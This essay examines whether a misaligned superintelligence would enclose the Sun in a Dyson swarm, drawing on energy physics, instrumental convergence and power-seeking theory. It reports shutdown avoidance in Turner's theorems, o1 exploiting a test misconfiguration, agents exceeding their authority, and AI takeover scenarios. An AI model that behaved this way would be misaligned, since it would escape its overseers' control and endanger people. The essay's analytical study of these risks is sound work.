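# Large-scale energy capture by advanced AI and what it would mean for people alive today

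## What does it mean to capture energy on the scale of a star?

People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about what such an AI would do with the Sun and what would then happen to people on Earth. AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* argues that a superintelligence would enclose the Sun to collect its light and leave no gap for Earth, killing people as a side effect. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from a technical AI safety group, also treats a huge industrial expansion as the default but considers human extinction unlikely, because keeping people alive would take very little of the AI's resources.

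The AI in this dispute is a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task, including science, engineering and strategy. Nobody has built one. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die* notes that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares acknowledge this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book arguing for the pessimistic view.

A misaligned AI is one whose goals go seriously against what its developers intended, and takeover means misaligned AI seizing effectively all power on Earth. Both definitions follow Redwood Research. Its definition of takeover excludes power that AIs acquire by paying or trading with humans, provided they mostly keep their side of the deals. It also excludes futures in which digital descendants of humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share of the power.

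An indifferent AI gives no weight to whether people live or die. A misaligned AI might instead care about people slightly, or want them dead. The two sides are closer on the purely indifferent case than their conclusions suggest. Redwood Research agrees that if AIs held all the power and had no reason, internal or external, to keep humans alive, every human would die, probably as a by-product of industry. The two sides mostly disagree about how likely an AI is to have no such reason.

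Nobody has observed any part of this scenario, so the evidence consists of physics, engineering estimates, economic models and argument. These deserve very different amounts of trust. Astronomers know the Sun's power output to four significant digits, while claims about the goals of a hypothetical AI are guesswork, though some of it is careful.

### The energy ladder

Data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI systems run, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of 55 gigawatts over the year. The agency puts it at 1.5% of the world's electricity demand and expects the share to reach about 3% by 2030.

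All human energy use is about 340 times larger. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts total supply in 2025 at more than 600 exajoules (10¹⁸ joules each), or an average of 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. The comparison is loose because this total includes coal, oil and gas, and roughly two-thirds of it is lost as waste heat. But a factor of three hardly matters here, since the next levels to be compared are thousands and then billions of times apart.

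| Source or use | Power in watts | Multiple of the row above | Kardashev number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, 2025 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | | 0.47 |
| All human energy supply, 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 340 | 0.73 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 9,000 | 1.12 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 billion | 2.06 |

The third row is the area of Earth's disc multiplied by the 1,361 watts that fall on each square metre facing the Sun at Earth's distance. People collect almost none of this directly. Clamons estimates in *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* that the world's solar panels absorb about 1,200 gigawatts of sunlight, less than a hundred-thousandth of what arrives, and turn about 240 gigawatts of that into electricity.

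The last step of the ladder is by far the biggest, and simple geometry explains why. Imagine a sphere centred on the Sun, with a radius *d* equal to Earth's distance from it. All the Sun's light passes through that sphere, whose area is 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*². The share of sunlight that Earth intercepts is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)².

With *R* at 6.4 million metres and *d* at 150 billion metres, this gives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. Dividing the third row of the table by the fourth gives the same answer. Both calculations confirm Yudkowsky's figure, which he got from a chatbot, OpenAI's o1, before checking its order of magnitude by hand.

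Both sides use this number. Yudkowsky treats it as energy that an AI would be giving up for nothing, while people who are more hopeful treat it as a sacrifice so small that the faintest concern for humans would be enough to justify it. The number doesn't show which of them is right, because it measures only how much the AI would give up, not whether it has any reason to do so.

### The Kardashev scale

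The right-hand column of the table comes from astronomy. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilisations by the power they command. His Type I was simply Earth as it stood that year, at about 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II had the output of its star and Type III the output of its galaxy. Carl Sagan proposed a tidier version in 1973, with Type 1 at 10¹⁶ watts, ten-billionfold steps between the types, and decimals for everything in between. The interpolation formula that usually carries his name is

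*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10,

where *P* is power in watts. (It does not actually appear in the book that people cite for it.) For humanity *P* is 1.9 × 10¹³, the logarithm is 13.28, and *K* is 0.73.

The scale is logarithmic, so a rating of 0.73 means humanity uses about one five-hundredth of the power of a Type 1 civilization and about one five-trillionth of the power of a Type 2. Humanity's *K* has also risen slowly, from about 0.58 in 1800 to 0.71 in 2000.

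Humans still capture very little energy in space. The astronomer Jason Wright (2023) estimates in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* that humans have put very roughly a tenth of a square kilometre of solar panels into orbit. That corresponds to a *K* of 0.14, or about 27 megawatts of electricity, which is less than many solar farms on the ground produce.

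### Dyson's argument

The idea of capturing all of a star's light began in fiction. Metavert's *Kardashev Scale* recounts how civilisations in Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937) enclose their stars in shells of matter. Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* also traces the idea to stories of the 1930s, and credits the physicist Freeman Dyson with the paper that led to the name "Dyson sphere".

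Dyson's *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* appeared in *Science* in 1960. Astronomers had just started planning to listen for radio signals from other civilisations, which only works if one of them is transmitting. Dyson wanted a sign that a civilisation would give off whether or not it cared to communicate. He reasoned that the supply of matter and energy ultimately limits an industrial species. In a solar system like ours, that supply is roughly the mass of Jupiter (2 × 10²⁷ kilograms) and the output of the Sun.

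He then gave rough estimates to show that using so much was "not absurd". At 1% growth a year, population and industry would grow by a factor of 10¹² in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would need about 10³⁷ joules, as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, would come to 2 tonnes per square metre and form a layer two or three metres thick. He thought this was enough for living space and the machinery to exploit the light. Dyson concluded that population pressure would drive any intelligent species to surround its star within a few thousand years of industrialising.

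The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only that the quantities are consistent with each other. The conclusion depends on growth continuing for millennia. Dyson expressly declined to predict that it would happen in our own solar system, and he later called the whole idea "a little joke", according to Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022).

Dyson also assumed very little about motive. Wright quotes a later essay, from 1966, in which Dyson says he need not discuss who would want such things or why, since anything physically possible might appeal to one technological society in a million. That is reason enough for an astronomer to look, because there are so many stars to search. But it doesn't help predict what one particular AI would do, so the AI argument needs a much stronger account of motive than Dyson offered.

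### Why it would be a swarm

A solid shell around the Sun would fail, though many readers have pictured one from the phrase "spherical shell" in Dyson's paper. If the shell did not orbit, every piece would fall into the Sun unless the neighbouring pieces held it up, as the stones of a dome do. The resulting compression is *GMρ*/2*r*, where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass, *ρ* the density of the material and *r* the shell's radius. The compression does not depend on the shell's thickness, so a thicker shell would be no safer.

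Readers annotating Dyson's paper on the website Fermat's Library estimated the stress in a shell at Earth's distance from the Sun at 2.4 × 10¹² pascals. Perfectly aligned chemical bonds could withstand about 10¹¹ pascals. The readers' estimate implies a material with about Earth's average density, but even at the density of water, the stress would be about four times what those bonds could withstand. Spinning the shell would support its equator but not its poles.

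A uniform shell would also drift. It exerts no net gravitational pull on a star inside it, so once a meteoroid nudged it off centre, no force would bring it back, and the shell would eventually hit the star.

Separate objects avoid both problems because each follows its own orbit and needs nothing to hold it up. A Dyson swarm is a very large number of separate collectors that orbit a star and together capture much of its light. "Dyson sphere" is still the general name for any such structure, solid or not, though Dyson himself pictured a loose collection of orbiting objects.

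A swarm also captures energy from its first collector onward, and that collector works as well as the billionth. Wright compares the gradual blocking of a star's light to a forest growing a canopy. An AI could therefore build a megastructure without deciding to at the outset, by adding collectors for as long as each one was worth building.

Whether there is enough material depends heavily on how thick the collectors are. Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at Earth's distance from the Sun would take roughly the mass of the Earth, several hundred times less than the Jupiter's mass of material in Dyson's proposal.

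### Why used energy leaves as heat

A swarm would have to get rid of nearly all the energy it captured, whatever it used that energy for. A computer turns electricity into heat as it runs, and a battery loses some energy as heat each time it discharges. Clamons points out that nearly all the sunlight that anything on Earth captures also ends up as heat. A swarm would get hotter until it radiated as much energy as it absorbed, and this outgoing energy is its waste heat.

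A swarm releases all the energy it captures, but it uses up the difference in quality between sunlight and heat. Physicists measure this quality with entropy, roughly the disorder that energy carries. Light from the Sun's surface, at about 5,800 kelvin, carries little entropy per joule. Heat leaving at 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm day on Earth, carries about nineteen times as much. A machine can put the energy to use before releasing it, as long as it passes on at least as much entropy as it received.

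Wright argues that for most of what a Dyson sphere might do, work should not be counted separately from waste heat, because computing, manufacturing or farming would happen inside the sphere and the energy they used would turn to heat there. Engineers count the two separately for an ordinary engine because its work goes elsewhere, as when a motor lifts a load. An exception would be something like a radio beacon, which sends energy away in an orderly form. In either case, the total energy leaving a steady swarm matches the star's output.

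The temperature follows from the size. For a complete sphere that radiates only outwards,

*T* = (*L* / 4π*d*²*σ*)^¼,

where *L* is the Sun's output, *d* the sphere's radius and *σ* the constant in the law for heat radiation from a black surface. At Earth's distance this comes to about 393 kelvin, or 120°C. At twice that distance, where Dyson placed his habitat, it is about 278 kelvin, or 5°C. An object that warm radiates most strongly at wavelengths of around 10 microns, in the infrared. From outside, an enclosed Sun would look like a dim, very large object giving off as much power as before in a form no human eye could see.

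Astronomers have looked for such objects. The IRAS satellite, launched in 1983, found about a million infrared sources. Dyson says in BBVA OpenMind that the search failed because too many natural objects, including young stars wrapped in dust, glow at these wavelengths. A later analysis of the IRAS data could have detected a sphere around a star as bright as the Sun within 300 parsecs (nearly 1,000 light years), a region containing about a million Sun-like stars. It found very few candidates, all of them ambiguous. A separate survey of some 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was reprocessing more than 85% of the starlight.

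These results are weak evidence against the idea that technological species routinely enclose their stars. They are much weaker evidence about whether doing so is possible, since there may be nobody nearby to do it.

### From habitats to computers

Dyson imagined builders who wanted somewhere to live, but the programmer Robert Bradbury replaced the living space with computers. Boing Boing's *A computer the size of a star would nest Dyson spheres* dates his proposal to 1997. Bradbury's *Matrioshka Brains* (1999) describes star-powered computers built as shells around a star, one inside another like Russian dolls. Each layer radiates heat only outwards, and the next layer runs on that heat, as Bradbury explained in a message headed *Reversible computing & MBrains*. Layers further out are cooler and need more radiator material, and the outermost radiates at close to the temperature of empty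 space. Wright has since calculated that the nesting gains little or nothing, but the broader idea of using a star to power thinking machines does not depend on it.

That change made the idea easy to use in writing about AI. The builders of a habitat have an obvious interest in keeping its inhabitants alive, but a star-sized computer needs no people, and nothing about its construction would protect anyone living nearby. A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the New Zealand magazine The Listener lists several ways people might die, including a Dyson swarm that leaves Earth in darkness and an AI that boils the oceans by using them as coolant.

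Yudkowsky's essay responds specifically to "effective accelerationists", who want AI development to go faster and claim that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He replies that the billionaire Bernard Arnault, with $170 billion, will not give a stranger $77, even though $77 is the same share of his fortune as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's total output.

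The comparison assumes an AI that wants all the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his argument needs at least one superintelligence that goes on to take all the sunlight, since a more easygoing one would stop at a few gigawatts. Dyson could rely on population growth to create that demand. An AI's demand would have to come from its goals, and Yudkowsky's condition is that the AI can always do slightly better, by its own standards, with slightly more energy.

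## Why would an advanced AI want as much energy as it can get?

Energy helps with almost everything, so an AI with almost any goal might gather a lot of it, even if it doesn't value energy itself. This is the idea behind instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals (the things they want for their own sake) would pursue the same means. The argument is easy to believe for the first few gigawatts, but extending it to the whole output of a star requires an extra assumption, and most of the dispute is about that assumption.

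### From some energy to all of it

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. In his account, a system that seeks goals will try to understand its own workings and improve them. As it improves, it will state its goals more precisely as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. It will then behave more and more like the rational agent of economic theory, which protects itself and its utility function, acquires resources and uses them efficiently. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

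The formal results that people cite in this debate nearly all assume a rational agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent works out how good each action's possible results would be, weights those values by their probabilities, and takes the action with the highest average.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, kept the idea but disliked the word "drive", because people don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, even though most have good reason to do it. He added the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that is right, a superintelligence's only final goal might be to calculate the digits of pi.

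Bostrom's case for unlimited acquisition comes down to five premises:

1. The AI has a goal that it can promote by acting on the physical world, and it is good at finding ways to do so.
2. With mature technology, it can turn matter and energy into almost anything it needs, such as computers, backup systems or defences.
3. More resources would always help at least slightly.
4. The cost of getting more falls so far that even a slight benefit is worth it.
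5. No rival prevents the expansion, and nothing in the AI's goals forbids it.

The premises that an AI has a physical goal and mature technology imply only that it would want some energy, not that it would keep acquiring resources until it reached physical limits. An AI that wanted to cure a disease would need to power its laboratories and computers, and then it might be finished. For the AI to keep acquiring energy, the benefit of having more must continue to outweigh what it gives up to get it.

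Let *b*(*E*) be the benefit, by the AI's own standards, of one more watt when it already has *E* watts, and let *c*(*E*) be the value of what it gives up to get that watt. The AI keeps adding watts as long as *b*(*E*) > *c*(*E*). It will want some energy if this holds when *E* is small, but it will want all the Sun's energy only if this holds for every *E* up to the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

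Bostrom's main argument is that acquiring more resources would take an advanced AI little effort. Once it can build a probe that copies itself, it only has to build one, so even a marginal benefit would be reason enough. He also argues that an AI with surprisingly modest goals would keep getting some benefit from more resources. An AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to defend that planet and to compute better ways of arranging it. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep recounting them to be more certain of the number.

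Bostrom says the paperclip example works if the AI gives up nothing that matters to it by acquiring more resources, but even a very small sacrifice is enough to spoil it. Suppose the AI is rechecking its paperclip count. There is a 1% chance that the count is wrong, each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, and each check uses resources worth one billionth as much to the AI as the paperclips. The seventh check is worth making, but the eighth is not. The AI would have reason to keep checking only if the sacrifice shrank as quickly as the benefit, or was zero. Probes that take few resources to build would reduce the sacrifice needed to expand, but wouldn't eliminate it.

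Bostrom also limits the conclusion to a superintelligence with no serious rivals, and he says nobody yet understands how uncertainty about rivals would change its reasons.

### Why an indifferent agent strips a region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the argument into a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). They wanted to answer people who expected powerful AIs to leave humans alone because there are so many resources elsewhere.

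In the model, the world consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions are available there, and an action may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows whichever plan gives the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if every state of that region gets the same score. The agent is indifferent to the region where people live.

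Whether the agent takes resources from that region depends on how many resources it would use to get them and what it could then do with them. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for the region that may need some resources to start with, but returns them all and produces something extra. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to make and later return it. If such a plan needs no resources at all, it is a "free lunch".

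Benson-Tilsen and Soares first prove that if a cheap lunch exists, and the agent can spare the resources to start it, then at least one of the agent's best plans includes a harvest. This only means that harvesting doesn't lower the agent's score. They then prove that *every* best plan includes a harvest if the harvest also supplies the resources for a plan elsewhere that scores higher than anything the agent could do without it. Their third theorem extends this to an agent that cares a little about the region. If the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth at most Δ*u* to the agent, it will still harvest there whenever the gain elsewhere is more than Δ*u*.

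A very small version of the toy "Bit Universe" shows how the conditions work. It has two regions of four bits each. The human region starts as 1011 and the other as 0000. The agent starts with no energy. It can burn any bit, which permanently turns the bit into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can use one unit to change a 0 into a 1.

| What the agent wants | Human region at the end | Other region at the end | Score |
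|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for each 1 in the other region | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |
| The same, plus 0.1 for each 1 in the human region | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |
| The same, but 2 for each 1 in the human region | 1111 | XX10 | 9 |
| Two 1s in the other region and nothing more | 1011, or partly burned | Two 1s | 2 |

If the agent in the top row left the human region alone, it would have to burn two bits of the other region to set the remaining two, and would score 2. It scores 4 by burning all four human bits. An agent that gives a little weight to the human region does the same, because burning the region gains it 2 points and preserving the region would add at most 0.4.

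With a weight of 2, the agent rearranges the human region instead of burning it, which still doesn't help people who wanted 1011. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same point about their own model, in which the agent either uses the region for fuel or reshapes it to suit itself.

The paper does not include the bottom row, but its definitions allow it. This agent is satisfied with two 1s, which it can get by burning two bits of the other region. Harvesting the human region therefore gains it nothing, and the theorem that guarantees a harvest no longer applies. The agent might take the human bits or leave them, because both plans score 2. If entering the human region lowered its score even slightly, it would leave them.

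The general theorems guarantee only that the agent performs at least one productive action in the region, not that it takes any particular amount. In the Bit Universe, the agent strips the region almost completely because its goal makes every additional 1 worth having and there are enough 0s left to change into 1s with the energy it takes. The model thus builds in Bostrom's assumption that more always helps.

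Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their theorems are not difficult and that their model is simple. Its agent in effect knows everything about its world and exists outside it. Even so, the model works well for its original purpose, which was to show that richer resources elsewhere give an AI no reason to leave Earth alone if it can gain more from Earth than it uses in the process. They estimate that a square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, with ten times that amount stored in living matter, and they think it implausible that harvesting this energy would use more resources than it yielded.

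### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues try to avoid assuming that an agent has particular goals. Thorstad describes their model in detail before criticising it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). In this model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. Future rewards are multiplied by *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so they count for less than present ones. Turner and colleagues ask what the agent would do under most ways of assigning rewards to the states.

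They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = [(1 − *γ*) / *γ*] × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward from the best plan that starts at *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being there already. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because power is about the future. The average runs over all the rewards the agent might have. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. Power in this sense is how well an agent could expect to do from its current state.

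Suppose that, after some relabelling of states, everything the agent could do from state B matches something it could do from state A. Turner and colleagues prove that A then has at least as much power as B for most rewards. They also prove that moving to A is optimal at least as often as moving to B, as long as the agent can reach the region each move leads to in only one way. Here, "most" means that at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour A as favour B.

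In a simplified case, a patient agent can either let someone shut it down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these three states. The highest reward goes to shutdown in two of them and to a state in the room in the other four, so the agent enters the room in four of the six.

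The theorems in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" are about keeping options open, and they apply most clearly to avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The theorems don't establish how many resources an agent would seek, and they don't cover capturing energy from stars.

### The critics, and a partial reply

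Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate. The first is that power would help with a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents would therefore pursue it. The argument for catastrophe depends on a third, stronger claim, that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Power's usefulness alone doesn't determine whether an agent would put it ahead of its other goals.

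He also objects to the counting in Turner's theorems. In his example, he replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can wander around forever but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, most reward functions favour entering it, which implies that engineers could make a dangerous AI safe by giving it a large enough Dreamland. This seems absurd because a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same, so the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would want.

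This objection also applies to capturing the Sun's energy. An AI with the Sun's whole output could bring about vastly more outcomes than one with a single power station, but this gives it no reason to want the extra energy if it regards nearly all the extra outcomes as equally good.

Thorstad's other objection to the counting is that people don't get their values at random. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. It would be odd to say that he could easily have had these values reversed, and listing more crimes he could commit against her does not make him more likely to commit one. He expects AIs to learn their values from training in a similar way. He argues that language models already understand instructions far too well to give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer quickly.

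His evidence for that last point is thin. When he put the tumour plan to GPT-4o, it declined on moral grounds. This shows that the model could give the answer people wanted to hear, but not what a much more capable agent would do when nobody could stop it. The comparison with his own upbringing also assumes that training works roughly as well on AIs as parents and society do on people, and in a misaligned AI, training has by definition gone seriously wrong. Still, such an AI's goals would not be drawn at random, and Turner's theorems give no way to apply results about random goals to them.

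In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow agrees, according to Thorstad, that superintelligent agents may lean towards keeping their options open. But he doubts that this would lead them to disempower people, since a world with fewer agents to deal with offers fewer options. Gallow also warns against making it true by definition that everyone has a reason to want power, as it would be if "power" just meant the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up.

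Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim against both critics. He considers an expected-utility maximiser whose goals are unknown. He assumes that the agent prefers some outcomes to others, that any such pattern of preferences is possible, and that each outcome is as likely as any other to be the one it prefers. He then compares situations by the "lotteries" they make available, meaning the sets of probabilities over outcomes that the agent could bring about.

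If one situation offers every lottery that another does, plus others, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even take some risk to get it. Tarsney thinks energy comes close to fitting this description, because more energy could raise the agent's chance of success at whatever it attempts. He admits that this treatment of energy is heavily idealised. A Dyson swarm, for example, opens some options but closes others, since an AI that turns a planet into collectors can no longer keep the planet intact.

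Two situations often can't be ranked by how much power they give an agent when each offers something the other lacks. In Tarsney's example with ten possible outcomes, an agent in the first situation can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3 in 12, leaving each of the others at 1 in 12. An agent that is happy with nine of the ten outcomes does better in the first situation, where it can rule out the bad one and have a 100% chance of satisfaction instead of 92%. An agent that is happy with only one outcome does better in the second, where its chance is 25% instead of 11%. Which situation gives more power therefore depends on what the agent wants, which was supposed to be unknown.

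Tarsney adds that this matters less for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about nearly anything is better than nearly every alternative. A superintelligence with a star at its disposal and no rivals is in this position, so his results apply better to it than to an AI that had to live among equals. He makes exceptions for an agent that already expects to do very well without seeking power, and for cases where seeking it would require large sacrifices. An AI with an easily satisfied goal could fall under the first exception.

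He does not argue that real AIs will have anything like random goals. He makes the fair point that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligence would be plenty to worry about. But nobody has derived such a probability from what is known about how AIs are trained.

### Goals that would not call for a star

An AI with a *bounded* goal, meaning one it can fully achieve, would eventually have no further use for energy. The two 1s in the table above are examples. Other goals favor using less energy. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible. An AI might also have an aversion to power. Tarsney replies that if its goals are unknown, an attraction to power is just as likely. That is correct, but it doesn't apply when developers deliberately try to train an aversion to power into their systems.

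Less obviously, an AI that discounts the future steeply enough might not expand, because the cost of expansion comes before the benefit. Imagine an AI that halves the value of everything for each day it has to wait, and a machine that returns a thousand times its cost after 30 days. The return is worth 1,000 / 2³⁰, or about one millionth of the cost, so the AI doesn't build the machine. Bostrom argues that steep discounting alone would not end an agent's expansion, since both the cost and the benefit of a probe launched in a hundred million years count for almost nothing today. But the cost would still come first, and Bostrom also lists a very high discount rate among the reasons a superintelligence might not bother to develop some technology.

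An AI that impatient would probably never build a Dyson swarm, but it might still take whatever it could easily reach, which would be on Earth. It would also be nearly useless for the long projects people want advanced AI for, so developers have a reason not to make one.

An AI might instead dislike change. If it wanted the whole solar system to stay roughly as it is, a swarm would be among the worst things it could build. If it disliked change only on Earth, it could still expand enormously everywhere else, and would have a motive to do so given Bostrom's point about defences. People might also dislike living under such an AI, since they change things on Earth all the time.

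The best-known proposal for an unambitious AI is *satisficing*, which means accepting any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Herbert Simon suggested it in 1956. A satisficer that needed a 95% chance of success could stop looking once it found a plan that offered that chance.

### Would some AI be ambitious anyway?

Yudkowsky's argument requires only one AI that wants all of a star's energy. He gives several reasons to expect such an AI even if developers also build unambitious ones.

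One reason is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that went to live in the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and left everyone alone, the company would consider it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped there, Meta or some other developer would continue. Companies want systems that can cure cancer, and he doubts that a system could do that without great persistence. In 2024 he pointed to OpenAI's model o1 as an early sign of this. In a computer security test, the program that o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the test system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and made that copy output the answer.

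Persistence at a task doesn't imply a desire for unlimited resources, though. Yudkowsky's other example is the chess program Stockfish, which contests every pawn because that is how it wins. But its goal is bounded, and it doesn't try to acquire more computers when the game is over. In OpenAI's account of o1, as he quotes it, the model took nothing that the answer didn't require. Since then, in 2025 and 2026, some AI agents have exceeded their authority and used systems that nobody offered them while pursuing a task. Their conduct has not shown that they would keep gathering resources after the task was done, or that they want resources for purposes of their own.

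The commercial argument also works only while developers are in charge and can replace an unambitious AI. If an unambitious AI had taken over, they could not replace it, and it might prevent anyone from building an ambitious one.

The argument is stronger if there are many advanced AIs, because it is then more likely that at least one wants energy without limit. Suppose developers build 50 superintelligences, and each has an independent 5% chance of wanting this. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. These figures are invented, and systems built by similar methods would probably not be independent. An AI that wanted unlimited energy would also have to get its way against the other 49. Still, anyone counting on AIs to want only limited energy needs this to be true of nearly all of them, for as long as people keep building them.

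Yudkowsky also argues that a lazy AI might build a successor that isn't lazy, because handing over the work would spare it effort. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same objection to satisficing, or aiming only for a good enough result, since creating a powerful agent to do the job is a reliable way to get that result.

That shows a satisficer could build such a successor, but not that it would, because many other plans would also be good enough. If the task is easy, the AI will probably find a simple plan first. If the task is to cure ageing, building a more powerful AI may well be the easiest plan, and developers have this sort of task in mind.

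Small chances also accumulate. If a satisficer had a 1 in 10,000 chance of building an unlimited successor each time it made a major decision, there would be a 63% chance that it had built one after 10,000 such decisions, and it might not be able to undo the result. A designer could try to prevent this by making the AI count the resources its creations use as its own. Nobody has shown whether this rule can be defined so that a superintelligence couldn't find a way around it.

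Yudkowsky's most technical reply concerns AIs with many goals. Training might leave an AI with a hundred different wants. He thinks a want that covers the whole world is simpler than one with neat limits on space, time and effort, so at least one of the hundred would probably be unlimited and would keep the AI wanting more energy.

An AI that adds its wants together can have reason to keep acquiring energy even if only one of them can never be fully satisfied. Suppose it has a hundred wants, and 99 are satisfied by the time it has a few gigawatts. The last adds *k* log *E* to the total, where *E* is the AI's power supply in watts and *k* is a very small positive number. After the first few gigawatts, one more watt adds *k*/*E*, which shrinks as *E* grows but never reaches zero. If the drawbacks of expanding are small enough, this want, the smallest of the hundred, determines how far the AI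 expands.

Yudkowsky's claim that unlimited wants are simpler than limited ones, and that training would therefore tend to produce them, is a guess he doesn't support with measurements. People are ambiguous evidence at best, because most seem content with a small part of the world but, as he points out, nobody has ever offered them the universe.

If an AI had a hundred wants and one of them called for as much energy as possible, another might be a mild preference for leaving existing creatures alone, or for not taking what belongs to someone else. If the AI simply added up its preferences, this one would not stop it from building a Dyson swarm, because it would lose too much energy by giving up the whole star. But the preference could still be enough for the AI to leave a gap in the swarm so that sunlight reaches Earth.

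## How much computing could the Sun power, and is collecting sunlight the best use of it?

The value of an extra watt to an AI depends on what the AI can do with it. Computing is the use people discuss most, because an AI runs on computers and almost any plan goes better with more calculation. Physics limits how much an ordinary computer can do with a given amount of energy, so we can work out how much computing the Sun could power.

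### The Landauer limit

A bit is a 0 or a 1, and erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. The old value can't simply vanish. It ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings that take up the heat. This minimum is the Landauer limit. At 300 kelvin it comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Dividing the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts by that gives about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second.

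Present chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires. Nvidia rates its B200, a leading AI chip of 2025, at about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on eight-bit numbers, using about 1,000 watts. That is 2.2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, nearly 80 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. This comparison overstates the gap, because each operation erases many bits. If it erases 300, which is a rough guess, the chip uses about 250,000 times the minimum.

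An AI could therefore get a few hundred thousand times more computing from each joule by improving its chips. The Sun's whole output is 7 × 10¹⁵ times the 55 gigawatts that data centres drew in 2025. Better chips would probably come first, since they need no industry in space, and they could delay a shortage of power for AI on Earth. But chip efficiency has a limit, so an AI that always wanted more computing would still have a reason to collect the Sun's energy.

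### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to steps that lose information. Flipping a bit loses none, because flipping it again restores the old value. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation using only reversible steps like this, as Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. The computer draws energy for each step from a store such as a battery and returns it afterwards. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) describe the basic method in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. The computer keeps all its intermediate results, writes out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to clear its memory.

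A reversible computer still uses some energy, because it needs fresh memory to write its answer and has to erase its errors. If it made one error in every million steps and had no other losses, the Sun could power 1.3 × 10⁵³ steps a second, a million times the earlier figure. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out that running a computation at a finite rate also produces entropy, and that the amount per step is inversely proportional to the time each step takes. A reversible computer therefore saves energy by running slowly, but needs more hardware to do the same work in the same time.

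That could make matter scarcer than energy. Lloyd calculates that a kilogram of matter could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, 4,000 times the number of erasures the Sun could power each second at 300 kelvin. But to reach that speed, all the computer's mass would have to become energy, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even with one error in 10¹⁰ operations, clearing the errors from this one-kilogram computer would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the Sun's whole output.

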